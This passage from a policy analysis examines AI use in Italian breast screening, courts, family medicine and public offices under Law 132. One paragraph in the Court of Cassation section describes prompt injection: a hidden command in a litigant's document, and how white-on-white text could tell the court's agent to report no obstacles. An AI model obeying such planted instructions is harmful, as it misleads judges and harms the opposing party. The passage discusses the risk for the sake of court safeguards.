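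In breast screening, standard double reading for 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings. MASAI's 44.2 per cent saving would reduce that to roughly 112,000, which implies that about 12,000 women would have a second reading because their mammogram scored 10. If radiologists read only those mammograms, twice each, the total would fall to about 23,000.

The number of cancers they would miss depends on how many score below 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of cancers that screening had detected. The following estimate applies that share to the cancers in MASAI's AI group.

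| For 100,000 women | Readings by radiologists | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 200,000 | 500 |
| AI-supported reading, as in MASAI | about 112,000 | 640 |
| The same, but nobody reads scores of 1 to 9 | about 23,000 | about 557 |

At screening, the programme would miss cancer in about 83 women whom the method in MASAI would diagnose. Radiologists would have to read roughly 1,100 low-scoring mammograms to find each of those cancers. The programme might still find more cancers than standard double reading, with about an eighth of the readings. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of detected cancers, which would reduce the number of missed diagnoses from 83 to about 42.

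These estimates combine results from different groups of women, and MASAI did not test a programme that left some images unread. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* also warns that sorting changes the radiologist's task. If she sees only high-risk mammograms, cancer is much more common among the images she reads, and she may unknowingly change how readily she calls an image suspicious. Some of the extra cancers would also be overdiagnosed.

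Women could benefit if radiologists spent less time reading images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, in programmes that already lack staff. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, thinks a lighter workload might shorten patients' waiting times. In a region where having radiologists read every image would mean long delays, Article 7(5) could lead to later diagnoses for some women.

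But the single reading in MASAI also guards against failures of the whole system. Suppose a hospital installs a new X-ray machine whose images the software scores too low. A radiologist who reads all the mammograms may notice within weeks that some cancers have a score of 2. If nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A programme could reduce this danger by having doctors read a random sample of the cleared images, but for women outside the sample, no doctor would have made the decision that the article reserves to doctors.

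A screening programme can also use AI in a way that leaves a real decision to doctors. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything, but the AI could not remove a radiologist's suspicion. This arrangement would satisfy even a strict reading of Article 7(5), but it saves no readings, so it offers little to a programme that is short of radiologists.

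## The AI tools in use in Italian courts and the instructions for them

Italian courts began using AI without any study comparable to the large medical trials. Their main tool is Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that works inside office programs such as Word and Excel.

### The Copilot trial

Magistrates already had a basic version of Copilot in October 2025, according to the CSM's *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025). The Ministry of Justice then started a wider trial. The CSM's *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2026, while the Messina news site Tempostretto gives 9 January, possibly the day magistrates received access. Tempostretto also reports that the ministry offered the tool to all magistrates,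 that each court district has a contact person for AI, and that the trial was due to end in the summer.

Ugo Scavuzzo, who presides over a section of the Messina tribunal, told Tempostretto that he uses Copilot to produce statistics on his section's work. He also finds it helpful for searching legal databases, for example on whether a civil court may raise a point that neither party has raised. He said he could not upload a lawyer's brief without first removing the parties' personal data. In tests with those data removed, he said, Copilot analysed a brief fairly well and could reliably reconstruct the facts for a judgment. But it offered no new legal solutions and the judge had to check its work, so it saved very little time on these tasks.

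This is one judge's impression, but the small time saving is a good sign, because proper checking is slow. It would be more worrying if a judge reported finishing twice as many judgments.

The CSM's update does not state how many magistrates use Copilot or how often. The nearest survey is UNESCO's 2023 survey of people working in the justice systems of 96 countries. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* reports its finding that 44 per cent of legal professionals already used AI in their work, but only 9 per cent of respondents had received training or guidance from their institution. These figures suggest that people start using AI before anyone instructs them. They don't measure use among Italian judges or lawyers specifically, and they predate the trial by more than two years. The CSM believes that lawyers often have better tools than judges, namely specialised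 legal systems that link each statement to its source.

The CSM's technical office reviewed the use of AI in the courts in April 2026, drawing mainly on the most advanced pilot projects, at the civil tribunal of Catania and the prosecutor general's office in Perugia. In one task, Copilot was asked to catalogue lists of properties and explicitly told to use only the documents supplied, but it included a municipality that does not exist and did not mark the entry as uncertain. The office also found invented web links and a tendency to fill gaps with unsupported inferences instead of reporting that information was missing.

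The CSM describes these kinds of error but not how often they occur, so it is unclear whether the tool is accurate enough for cataloguing or how it compares with a clerk. On 10 May the ministry's technology department accepted some of the criticisms and acknowledged that using Copilot in the courts without guidance carries risks. It announced a help desk and a "multi-model" approach, in which it would no longer rely on a single AI model.

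### How the Court of Cassation tested an agent on tax appeals

The Court of Cassation tried a more specific use of Copilot. For two months, its tax section tested an AI agent, a version of the assistant set up for a single task, on the screening of new appeals. Assistants in the Court's trial office (*Ufficio per il processo*) normally do this work, which means reading each file and filling in a form. The weekly magazine Famiglia Cristiana describes the procedure:

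1. A member of staff uploads the documents of the appeal.
2. The agent, which Judge Gianluca Grasso trained for the task, fills in the form. It records the subject, the history of the case, the grounds of appeal, any preliminary obstacles and the parties' arguments. It uses only the uploaded documents and has no access to databases of precedents.
3. A magistrate compares the form with the original file.
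4. The magistrate enters the result by hand in the Court's platform, which the agent cannot reach.

The result determines the type of procedure and which section receives the appeal. People exercise judgment when Grasso designs the form, when the member of staff chooses the documents, and above all when the magistrate compares the form with the file. Entering the result by hand stops the agent from changing the Court's records, but it doesn't prove that anyone checked the form, since a person can copy text without thinking.

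If a taxpayer's appeal contains five grounds and the agent lists only four, the form still looks complete, and the magistrate will notice the omission only if she reads the whole appeal. A false entry is easier to catch. If the agent wrongly marks the appeal as late, for example, she has a reason to check the dates. British radiologists had similar difficulty noticing cancers that the software had not marked.

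Under Article 380-bis of the code of civil procedure, the Court can propose to close an appeal it considers inadmissible or manifestly unfounded, and the appeal then counts as withdrawn unless the appellant asks for a decision within 40 days. A form that wrongly reports an obstacle, or leaves out the best ground, could make such a proposal more likely. Choosing a section is mostly an organisational task, but deciding whether an obstacle exists means applying the law, which Article 15(1) reserves to a magistrate.

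Confining the agent to the uploaded documents reduces the risk of invented precedents but doesn't remove the risk of invented facts, as the nonexistent municipality showed. The documents can also contain hidden instructions. Famiglia Cristiana reports that in July 2026 a Brazilian labour court found a hidden command in a party's document, meant to influence any AI system that analysed it. An appellant in Rome could do the same by adding a line of white text on a white page telling the agent to report no obstacles, and the magistrate would see nothing unusual in the appeal.

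Famiglia Cristiana gives no figures for the agent's accuracy, although it reports that the Court is considering extending the test beyond tax cases. The Court could measure accuracy fairly easily by having the trial office complete 300 forms without seeing the agent's versions, then having a judge resolve the differences by checking the files. It would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, because suppliers update their models and the updates may change how they behave.

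### The CSM's first recommendations

In its recommendations of 8 October 2025, the CSM considered that no system then available met the AI Act's standards for high-risk use. It therefore ruled out unauthorised AI in "judicial activity in the strict sense". For other work, it relied on the Act's exemption in Article 6(3) for narrow, preparatory or otherwise harmless tasks and listed twelve examples, including searching legal scholarship, preparing hearing calendars, making tables and slides, translating texts and correcting a draft's grammar and style. Magistrates may use AI for these tasks only with tools supplied within the ministry's system, in a traceable way and with human review.

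In one example that goes further, offices that handle simple, repetitive matters may use AI to write standard drafts, which the magistrate or the magistrate's staff then adapt to each case. Such a draft resembles the pre-written refusal letter on the railway clerk's screen.

The CSM is more wary of AI searches for precedents. Judges may use AI to search a database and sort the results by subject. But a system that picks the "most relevant" rulings, suggests the prevailing interpretation or generates an outline of the reasons can affect the judge's assessment, so it falls outside the exemption. Miele (2026), writing from inside the council, explains in *Digitalizzazione della giustizia, Intelligenza Artificiale e autogoverno* that finding a precedent is in theory only a step towards a decision, but a persuasive precedent often settles the case.

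The recommendations require magistrates to check every output and make sure they could reach the same conclusion on their own. Magistrates must not enter sensitive or confidential data, even indirectly, because AI can sometimes identify people in anonymised documents by combining the documents with other data. Experiments with case files could continue in a protected environment, with anonymised data, as in Bologna, Catania and Milan.

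The CSM also warns of automation bias. It argues that judges can resist this bias only if they have enough time to check the results, so AI should mainly give them more time to decide cases, rather than increase output. This fits the research that links automation bias to workload. However, the recommendations do not reduce caseloads, and a court with a large backlog will be tempted to use any time saved on more cases.

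*IA e machina sapiens della giustizia* (Iannone, 2026), a practical guide published in June, turned the recommendations into instructions that judges can apply in their daily work. Iannone, a judge at the Naples Court of Appeal, allows extractive summaries, which copy parts of a document, such as the numbered grounds of an appeal, without assessing them. She forbids abstractive summaries, which select and reword what matters. A judge may therefore ask an AI tool for a list of the precedents that a brief cites, but not for the facts "relevant to the decision".

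This test is clear, and a judge can apply it to her own request before sending it. But it also rules out much of what makes a summary useful, since a judge with a 900-page file wants to know which pages matter. Iannone warns of function creep, in which a tool that a court introduced to organise work is gradually used for evaluation too.

### Reconstructing a case and evaluating it

Five weeks after Iannone's guide appeared, the CSM relaxed the rules. Its update of 22 July 2026 condenses the earlier examples into seven and adds five uses that involve real case files:

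- classifying the documents in a case by type and function;
- analysing the parties' documents to reconstruct their positions;
- summarising documents for classification and archiving;
- comparing the parties' positions to identify what the judge must decide and what needs proof;
- filling in standard forms, such as European arrest warrants, which the magistrate must check and complete.

The CSM allows magistrates to use Copilot in the "analytical and reconstructive" phase of a case, but not for legal, interpretative or decision-making assessments. They still may not use AI to formulate the operative part of a judgment, which states who wins and what the court orders, or leave the drafting of judicial measures to it.

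The leaking roof case shows that the two phases are hard to separate. The owner blames bad workmanship, and the builder replies that the owner complained too late. Copilot lists two disputed points, the cause of the leak and the date of the complaint. Under "background" it mentions a letter in which the builder admitted that the tiles were badly laid. Under Article 1667 of the civil code, an owner doesn't have to complain in time if the builder has acknowledged the defect, so the letter may make the date irrelevant. Nobody can classify the letter correctly without applying the law. A judge who works from Copilot's list might spend the hearing on the date and never ask about the letter.

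In *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato*, written after the update, Iannone accepts that reconstruction can steer a judge by making some information stand out, but she thinks careful design can control the risk. The system should use fixed categories, give the exact source of each statement, separate its own inferences from what the documents state, and report gaps and contradictions. She also warns that a system that independently identifies legally relevant questions comes close to the AI Act's high-risk category. Comparing the parties' positions to find what the judge must decide looks very much like identifying such questions.

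Magistrates may use Copilot with case files only inside the ministry's own system, since the CSM bans consumer versions. They must be trained and must check every output before using it. Where possible, they should also use structured instructions that tie the answer to the documents. In automated sequences of tasks, like those in Catania, the program must pause until a magistrate expressly approves the result.

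A blocking checkpoint is the most promising of these conditions because it doesn't depend on memory or goodwill, but people can still click through it without checking anything. Iannone argues that a real checkpoint must require work that others can verify, such as comparing an entry with its source or correcting it. The experiments on early judgments suggest another option, which the CSM did not adopt. The judge would write down the disputed points before seeing Copilot's list.

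The CSM now recommends anonymising files as good practice but no longer requires it, and it calls urgently for suitable software. It made the change after the ministry gave assurances about Microsoft's service on 12 February 2026. Microsoft stores the data in Italy, keeps the ministry's system separate from those of other customers and does not train its models on judicial data. In October 2025 the CSM had called contractual guarantees from commercial suppliers an unsatisfactory solution. The new assurances are partly technical, and the ministry can verify where the data are. But they concern confidentiality and do not address the factual errors reported in the technical office's review, such as an invented town in a summary.

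The CSM concludes that standard Copilot is not adequate in the long term and that courts need a system designed for legal work. It still allowed courts to use Copilot on case files. The best argument for this is that some judges already use commercial chatbots without supervision, and an authorised program at least protects the parties' data.

### The tax courts' guidelines

The CSM's instructions do not bind tax judges, who have their own governing council, the Consiglio di Presidenza della Giustizia Tributaria. Its *Delibera n. 275/2026* (2026) sets out guidelines for them. The council adopted it on 3 March 2026, two weeks after the Palermo tax court filed the judgment containing a chatbot's message.

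Much of the text follows the CSM's first recommendations, but the council pays more attention to expert evidence because tax cases often depend on accounts and valuations. A judge may use an approved system to look for statistical anomalies or faulty logic in an expert's report. She may use the result only as a reason to question the expert or to explain why she disagrees, never as evidence. The council also lets courts use AI to group similar appeals so that they can treat them alike.

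| Task | CSM, October 2025 | CSM, July 2026 | Tax courts, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a real case file | Protected experiments with anonymised data | Allowed in the ministry's Copilot, for classification and archiving | Possible with tools that the Ministry of Economy supplies |
| Identifying settled case law | Outside the exemption if the system suggests the prevailing view | No specific change | Allowed as a research aid |
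| Checking an expert's report | Not listed | Not listed | Allowed, to prompt further questions |
| Drafting | Standard drafts in simple matters | Standard forms; the drafting of judicial measures may not be left to AI | AI may not replace the judge, but the council plans to test drafting tools |

The two councils disagree most clearly about precedents. The CSM worries about a system that suggests the prevailing interpretation, while the tax council welcomes one that points out settled case law and conflicts between rulings. The tax council does firmly reject "predictive justice", meaning systems that forecast the outcome of a case from earlier ones. In practice the difference may be small, because a judge who learns that 92 per cent of similar appeals failed has received something very like a forecast.

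The tax council's guidelines add one safeguard that the CSM's lack. A judge who relies on algorithmic support must exercise effective control over it and show this in "reinforced reasoning" (*motivazione rafforzata*). Italian courts normally use this term for the fuller reasons an appeal court must give when it convicts someone the first court acquitted. If a tax judge had to explain how she checked a program's output, the taxpayer would learn that she had used a program and could challenge the check on appeal. The guidelines do not specify what the extra reasons must contain, and a judge could have a chatbot write them.

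The guidelines also misdescribe Law 132. The council cites Article 10 as the provision that limits AI in the courts to a supporting role, but Article 10 sets up the AGENAS health platform. The council also states that a measure is invalid if human oversight of the AI was merely formal. Law 132 contains no such sanction, so a taxpayer who relied on this passage would have to find another legal basis for annulling the judgment.

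### Who chooses the courts' software

Under Article 15(2) of Law 132, the Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising justice services, simplifying judicial work and ancillary administration. Article 15(3) also gives it temporary power to authorise AI tools in the ordinary courts. Before using that power, the ministry must consult AgID, the government agency that promotes digital public services, and the national cybersecurity agency, but it need not consult the CSM.

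Dal Canto and Rovelli (2025), in *Il modello costituzionale di ordinamento giudiziario e la sfida della digitalizzazione*, argue that this arrangement threatens judicial independence. The phrase "simplifying judicial work" is so broad that it could easily cover judging itself. The ministry will probably act by regulation, although Articles 108 and 111 of the Constitution require a statute for the organisation of the judiciary and the conduct of trials. Dal Canto and Rovelli also think the two agencies lack the independence that the AI Act requires of national authorities, because both answer to the prime minister. The CSM made similar complaints in an opinion dated 24 September 2025, one day after Law 132. According to Miele, it also objected that the law did not require the public administration's AI servers to be in Italy.

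Dal Canto and Rovelli criticise the CSM too. A draft of the October recommendations claimed a role equal to the ministry's in testing and introducing AI. The final version refers only to the council's "unavoidable presence" in the governance of AI, which they see as a sign of resignation.

Defenders of Article 15 can answer that Article 110 of the Constitution makes the minister responsible for organising and running justice services, subject to the CSM's powers. Someone has to buy the software and secure the network, and thousands of magistrates can't each choose their own system. Article 15(1) gives the ministry no say in decisions on the law or the evidence. The two institutions have also worked together. The CSM raised its questions about data in a joint committee on 20 January 2026 and received the ministry's answers within about three weeks. In its July update, the CSM accepts that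 only the ministry may choose and authorise the systems.

This reply is convincing on security and purchasing, but less so on the content of the tools, as De Robbio's example of the filtered research tool showed. Dal Canto and Rovelli cite no case in which the ministry has used software to steer judges, but they worry that the law provides no protection if a future minister tries. As they point out, the Constitutional Court has long required the minister and the CSM to cooperate loyally, so the Court might read a duty to consult the CSM into Article 15. Until it does, the cooperation of early 2026 depends on the goodwill of both sides.

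On 30 July 2026, more than fifty heads of tribunals and prosecutors' offices, including those of Rome, Milan, Naples and Turin, publicly appealed to the state's highest authorities. The technology news site Key4biz reports that they asked for a public consultation on the government decrees that were to implement Law 132, and for hearings that would include the CSM and the lawyers' national council. They wanted judicial data to stay on public or approved infrastructure and never be used to train commercial models. They also preferred public AI systems whose code and training data experts could inspect.

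Some of their other proposals concern human judgment. They asked for rules that would have magistrates treat AI output as a hypothesis to verify and let others document that they did so. Trainee magistrates should do part of their research and drafting without AI, so that they learn the skills needed to check it. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether experienced professionals lose such skills, but a trainee who never acquires them is in a weaker position than a doctor who once had them.

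The signatories objected to the draft decrees' clauses ruling out extra spending, because training, anonymisation software and public infrastructure all cost money. They were less worried about government agencies than Dal Canto and Rovelli were, since they wanted the cybersecurity agency to control the infrastructure directly.

### What the instructions add and who checks them

The CSM's instructions supply much of the practical detail missing from Article 15. Under the July update, for example, the judge in the leaking roof case clearly broke the rules by leaving the drafting to the program, even if she agreed with every word.

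On this point the CSM is stricter than the Cagliari Court of Appeal, which treated the chatbot's paragraph in the Oristano judgment as help with drafting. The CSM allows AI to correct a judge's own prose, but writing her reasons is hard to describe as a correction of style. The two positions can coexist because the CSM tells magistrates how to work, while the court had to decide whether a judgment should stand. A losing party could cite the CSM's distinction between reconstructing and evaluating to help interpret Article 15, but not as a separate ground for annulment.

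Compliance depends first on the magistrate who uses the tool. In October 2025 the CSM asked the ministry for periodic audits of AI's effects on judicial work, and the July update does not mention that any have begun. The cybersecurity agency inspects only the systems. The CSM has also reserved the option of appointing a permanent group, possibly with outside experts, to evaluate the systems independently. Such a group could find out how often Copilot invents facts, but not necessarily whether a particular judge had noticed.

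Microsoft stores the content of magistrates' exchanges with the ministry's Copilot in Italy, which could make it possible to check whether a judge delegated a particular decision to it. An appellant who suspected this would at least have these records to request. But the records also show how a judge thinks, what she doubts and how fast she works, and the ministry runs the system that holds them. The heads of the judicial offices therefore want a ban on using them to assess magistrates or profile their decisions.

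Iannone proposes keeping a record of the prompts, outputs and checks for significant uses, with strict limits on who may read it, for what purpose and for how long. For example, an appeal court might open the record of a single case if the judgment contained an invented fact. Neither the CSM's instructions nor Article 15 provides for such a procedure.

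## The AI tools in use in Italian health care and public offices

The health service has commissioned an AI tool specifically for doctors, whereas the courts began with a general office assistant. The tool, Mia (short for *Medicina e Intelligenza Artificiale*), is the platform that Article 10 of Law 132 assigns to AGENAS, though the project is older than the law. Its budget is 50 million euros under Italy's EU-funded recovery plan, according to AGENAS slides by Delfrate (2025). BV Tech won the 8.3-million-euro tender to set up and run the platform, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

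### How Mia answers a doctor

*Mia, l'AI che affiancherà i medici di famiglia italiani* (Beltrame, 2026) explains that Mia uses retrieval-augmented generation. The program first searches a fixed collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the passages it found. A doctor can describe a patient's symptoms, such as a cough that has lasted two months, on a computer or in an app, and Mia suggests possible diagnoses, tests and first treatments. It also advises on managing chronic illnesses and on prevention, such as which patients qualify for a vaccine.

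AGENAS owns the document collection, which includes national clinical guidelines, legislation, Health Ministry papers and care pathways. According to *Una piattaforma di Intelligenza Artificiale a supporto dell'assistenza primaria* (Broccolo, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), the tender requires Mia to show the doctor which sources it used in each session. The doctor can then check whether a guideline really recommends a scan at this stage. Mia could still pick a guideline for children when the patient is 70, or miss an exception in the next paragraph. In the courts, Copilot invented a municipality even though its instructions limited it to the documents supplied.

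The tender describes four levels of the platform, numbered 0 to 3. Level 0 answers questions from the document collection and has no access to patients' data. The higher levels would gradually connect Mia to patients' electronic records, apply machine learning to individual cases and finally learn from the whole population. For now, AGENAS plans to activate only level 0.

This limit makes it easier for the doctor to keep the decision that Article 7(5) leaves to her. Because Mia can't open the patient's file, the doctor has to examine him, choose the relevant facts and ask Mia a question. She is like the railway clerk who consults the program, rather than the one who finds "refuse" already filled in. But Mia also can't flag a fact the doctor forgot to type, such as a blood thinner that another doctor prescribed.

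Doctors want the limit removed. Silvestro Scotti, who leads the family doctors' union FIMMG, told the news agency ANSA that Mia must work with patients' electronic records, as La Nación's *Salud* reports. The doctors whom Broccolo and colleagues interviewed also considered a single interface essential. If Mia were connected to the records, it could catch the forgotten blood thinner. But it could also show a suggestion before the doctor had asked anything, and she would then be confirming a proposal. If AGENAS moves to the higher levels, it could keep some of the present advantage by having the doctor enter her own first diagnosis before Mia shows one.

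### A trial behind schedule

AGENAS planned to test Mia with at least 1,500 family doctors for 12 months from 1 January 2026. In Umbria, 165 doctors were to take part, according to La Voce del Territorio Umbro's *Intelligenza artificiale per la medicina di famiglia* (2026). The first training session there took place only on 16 September, with about 60 doctors, according to Umbria 24's *Sanità, in Umbria la sperimentazione della piattaforma di intelligenza artificiale 'Mia'* (2026). The doctors worked through practical cases and tried a speech-to-text function.

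In July, Corriere Romagna's *Emilia-Romagna, intelligenza artificiale a supporto delle decisioni dei medici* (2026) announced a trial with 134 doctors in that region. Piacenza, a province there, will start in January 2027 with eight doctors and continue for 18 months, according to Libertà's *L'intelligenza artificiale entra in ambulatorio* (2026). AGENAS had meant to begin extending the platform beyond the trial in January 2027. Other regions may be on time, but because of these two late starts there can't yet be much evidence from Mia on how doctors behave under Article 7.

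Broccolo and colleagues give an expansion target of 15,000 doctors by 2029. Beltrame describes successive groups of 3,000, 7,500 and 15,000 after the first 1,500, which would total 27,000. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from an analysis of the tender documents.

Reports also differ on whether Mia is already certified. La Nación calls it a certified platform, but Beltrame, writing in the same month, says the process of certifying it as a medical device has yet to begin. European rules normally require an outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. If Mia needs one, it would count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's duties for such devices start only in August 2028. Much of the planned expansion could happen before then.

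### What the data protection authority has said

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has influenced Mia's design more than Law 132 has. Broccolo and colleagues write that Mia excludes patients' data because of AGENAS's agreements with the Garante. Under Article 10, AGENAS also needs opinions from the Garante, the Health Ministry and the national cybersecurity agency before it specifies which data the platform will process and how.

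In a press release reproduced in ExPartibus' *La sanità toscana partecipa alla sperimentazione nazionale sull'IA*, Tuscany's regional government calls Mia the only AI tool in Italy to have received the Garante's approval. But Garante Privacy (2026), the authority's account of its work in 2025, mentions only continuing discussions with the ministry and AGENAS about the platform. Both accounts could be true if the authority accepted a version without patients' data. Even then, its approval would concern privacy and would not show that Mia's suggestions are accurate.

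The phrase "no patient data" also needs a qualification. Libertà reports only that Mia will not receive data that identify patients. A doctor can hardly ask about a case without giving an age, symptoms and current medicines, and she may mention a name when she dictates the question. Regione Piemonte's *Deliberazione della Giunta Regionale 29 dicembre 2025, n. 15-2114* (2025) allows for this. It rules out the use of patients' health data by the region and its local health authorities, but leaves any clinical content the platform uses to AGENAS.

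In 2023, before Law 132, the Garante issued ten points on AI in national health services, drawing on the Council of State's rulings. According to FIMMG's summary, they require transparent decision-making, human supervision of automated decisions and algorithms that do not discriminate. Patients should be able to find out which clinical or health policy decisions rely on automated processing, and to receive clear information about its logic. Parliament later deleted a similar right to information about a program's logic from the bill that became Law 132. The ten points are guidance and rest on the GDPR, whose duties to explain are also limited, so they don't replace that right.

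In December 2022 the Garante also fined three local health authorities in Friuli Venezia Giulia 55,000 euros each for using an algorithm to classify patients by their risk of complications from Covid-19. They had used patients' records without an adequate legal basis and without properly informing the patients. Article 7(5) would have been little help to these patients, because the health authorities had sorted them without their knowledge but left their doctors free to decide on treatment. The Garante could act because the GDPR gave it a power that Article 7 does not provide.

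### Whether anyone records a doctor's disagreement

The agreement that Piedmont approved for the trial requires doctors to use Mia a minimum number of times, attend training, complete questionnaires and give feedback. AGENAS assesses indicators of satisfaction and benefit every three months. The agreement does not mention recording whether doctors follow Mia's suggestions. It leaves the detailed indicators to a separate participation protocol, which could include one for this.

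At level 0, the platform could not record by itself when a doctor did not follow Mia's suggestion. If Mia suggests a chest scan and the doctor decides to wait, the doctor makes that choice in her own software, which is not connected to the platform. AGENAS could learn of it only if Mia later prompted the doctor to report what she had done. As of late October 2026, no figures on how often doctors reject Mia's suggestions were public.

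AGENAS could collect data on how doctors use Mia's suggestions by asking them, at the end of each session, to mark the suggestion as followed, partly followed or rejected and briefly explain why. A low rejection rate alone wouldn't prove automation bias, so AGENAS would also need an expert panel to judge a sample of cases without seeing what Mia had suggested. The training environment, Mia Lab, already collects doctors' observations, but voluntary comments tend to come from people who noticed a problem, and doctors who unknowingly accept a wrong suggestion won't report it.

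### Non-binding suggestions and the doctor's employer

Article 10 calls Mia's suggestions "non-binding", so a doctor may lawfully ignore them, though she may have reasons not to. In June 2025, Broccolo and colleagues surveyed the managers of 24 health authorities, 16 of them in northern Italy. When asked about their own role in running the platform, 58 per cent chose monitoring its use and doctors' adherence to it, the most common answer. Half expected their checks on prescribing to include assessments based on adherence. Just over half favoured bonuses for doctors who reduced variation in their prescriptions.

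Suppose Mia suggests the standard blood sugar target for an 88-year-old woman with diabetes. Her doctor accepts a higher level because the woman lives alone and has already fallen once when her sugar dropped too low. Article 7(5) protects this kind of judgement. But a doctor with many such patients will have a low adherence score, and she may lose a bonus or have to explain herself, even though Mia's suggestions would not be legally binding.

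Managers have good reason to look at variation, because two doctors in the same town may treat identical patients differently out of habit. Most of those surveyed also wanted to work with family doctors to design how the platform is used, and they put better care well ahead of saving money. They have not introduced adherence scores either. AGENAS is monitoring the trial centrally without involving the health authorities, though it expects to need them later.

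The same record could be used to show that a doctor exercises judgement or to pressure her to stop, depending largely on who reads it. Peer review is one way to separate the two uses, and 88 per cent of the managers thought it could be useful if organised well. Other family doctors could read the reasons for a sample of departures and see that the woman's higher target was sensible, which they couldn't tell from an average.

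#### Time to check

Family doctors have the legal authority to reject a suggestion and, at level 0, have more information about the patient than Mia does, but they lack time. Broccolo and colleagues report that a family doctor has an average of 600 chronically ill patients, who together make about 50 requests a day. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each request. Opening two guidelines to check an answer could take most of that time.

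Mia might save time on searching, but the doctors interviewed hoped above all for less paperwork, and level 0 does not fill in forms or read the patient's record. A doctor who has to open another program and type in the case may use Mia only enough to meet the trial's minimum. Nearly half of the managers expected only 25 to 50 per cent of doctors to use the platform systematically.

### Doctors' ethics and their present habits

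The medical profession had its own rule reserving decisions to doctors before Parliament wrote one. Article 13 of the doctors' 2014 code of ethics says that prescribing for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and rehabilitation is the doctor's exclusive responsibility and cannot be delegated. The code does not mention AI, but a doctor who let a program choose a medicine would have been delegating. Article 7(5) put this rule into statute. The professional orders can discipline a doctor for breaching the code, but Article 7 itself contains no such sanction.

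Between March and June 2025, Broccolo and colleagues interviewed 21 family doctors who held prominent positions in unions and scientific societies. The doctors disagreed about whether they had a duty to tell patients about the use of AI. Some thought that a doctor should always do so. Others feared that telling patients would damage trust, and one did not really feel obliged to mention it. A significant share would decide depending on the patient.

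Law 132 took effect a few months later. Its Article 7(3) gives every patient the right to know, so a doctor can no longer easily justify telling only those she expects to understand. The law therefore calls for some doctors to change what they do, although nobody has measured whether they have. AGENAS representatives also supported openness in a focus group in July 2025. Broccolo and colleagues expect the agency to write guidance on how to tell patients about Mia.

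The researchers first sought doctors interested in technology, so their interviewees were probably more favourable to AI than the average doctor. Even these doctors worried about losing the habit of clinical reasoning, and one spoke of the risk of becoming "un timbro", a rubber stamp. Part of this worry concerned patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis and expect the doctor to confirm it, a pressure that rules about the doctor's own tools cannot remove.

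Some doctors already use commercial products. Giornale di Brescia's *Mia, l'intelligenza artificiale che può aiutare i medici di famiglia* quotes Angelo Rossi, a local FIMMG official, who uses OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions from published research. His colleague Giovanni Gozio is testing a device that records the visit with the patient's permission and fills in a digital form, which he can correct. Gozio considers this the right use of AI because it frees doctors from paperwork to concentrate on clinical work. The device makes no suggestions, but its summary can affect a later decision. For example, if it leaves out a remark about chest pain, a doctor who opens the form six months later won't know that anything is missing.

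The two doctors' examples show that a doctor doesn't have to wait for the national platform to use AI, and that the safeguards AGENAS places on Mia will cover only part of the AI that doctors use. Two examples are too few to show how common these tools are.

### AgID's guidelines for public offices

Public offices have no single platform like Mia. Their general guidance on AI comes from AgID, the government's digital agency, which in February 2025 opened a public consultation on draft guidelines for adopting AI. The draft mainly sets organisational tasks for offices: planning their use of AI, assessing its risks, training their staff and keeping humans in control.

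The draft predates Law 132 by seven months, so it could not cover what Article 14(2) requires of the official who signs. As a consultation draft, it also does not bind public offices, unlike guidelines that AgID formally adopts under Article 71 of the code of digital administration.

Guidelines would help a housing official who signs sixty refusals in an afternoon only if they dealt with her working conditions. They could require the office to show her the documents behind the software's proposal, let her change the proposal without asking a superior, and set a workload that leaves her time to read. They could also specify what the log should contain, which Article 14(1) on traceability leaves undefined.

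### Systems at the social security institute and the revenue agency

INPS, the national social security institute, and the *Agenzia delle Entrate*, the revenue agency, handle so many cases that they automated parts of their work well before Law 132. The systems below differ in how much they leave to an official. The third column describes what a person does before the office takes a measure against someone.

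| System | Input and output | What a person does next |
|---|---|---|
| INPS mail sorting | Reads certified e-mails and sends each to the office responsible | An official in that office deals with the request |
| Savio, formerly used by INPS | Scored sick notes to select workers for a home visit | A doctor examined the worker |
| VeRa, revenue agency | Compares bank account data with tax data and lists taxpayers who may have evaded tax | An official examines the case before any assessment |
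| Automated check of tax returns | Compares a return with data the agency holds and calculates any tax still due | Possibly nothing before the notice goes out |

The main danger with the mail sorter is delay. It doesn't decide claims, and an official who receives a message by mistake can forward it. But if the program sends an urgent appeal to the wrong office, the official who should decide it doesn't know it exists and can't overrule the program until somebody finds the message. Article 14(2) makes a person responsible for procedures as well as measures, and routing a message is arguably part of the procedure.

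Savio left the medical judgement to a doctor, who could find that the worker really was ill. But the doctor had no say in who received a visit, so, as in Friuli, the human who made the final decision could not correct an unfair selection. In 2018 the Garante objected that INPS lacked an adequate legal basis for profiling sick workers, and INPS stopped using the scores.

#### What the taxpayer can add

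Officials can more easily disagree with VeRa, the revenue agency's tool. A 2019 law allows the agency to analyse account data after replacing taxpayers' names with codes. In an opinion of July 2022, the Garante accepted the agency's plans subject to safeguards, including human involvement. If VeRa lists a hairdresser who declared 18,000 euros and received 40,000 more in her bank account, the official has a reason to investigate, but the listing doesn't establish that the money was income.

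Under Article 6-bis of the taxpayers' statute, the agency normally has to send her a draft of the assessment and allow at least 60 days for comments. She can reply that her parents gave her the money to buy a flat, and attach a record of the bank transfer. The official then has a fact that the program lacked and time to consider it. If he rejects her explanation, he must give reasons. These rules protect his independence better than a general statement that he keeps the power to decide.

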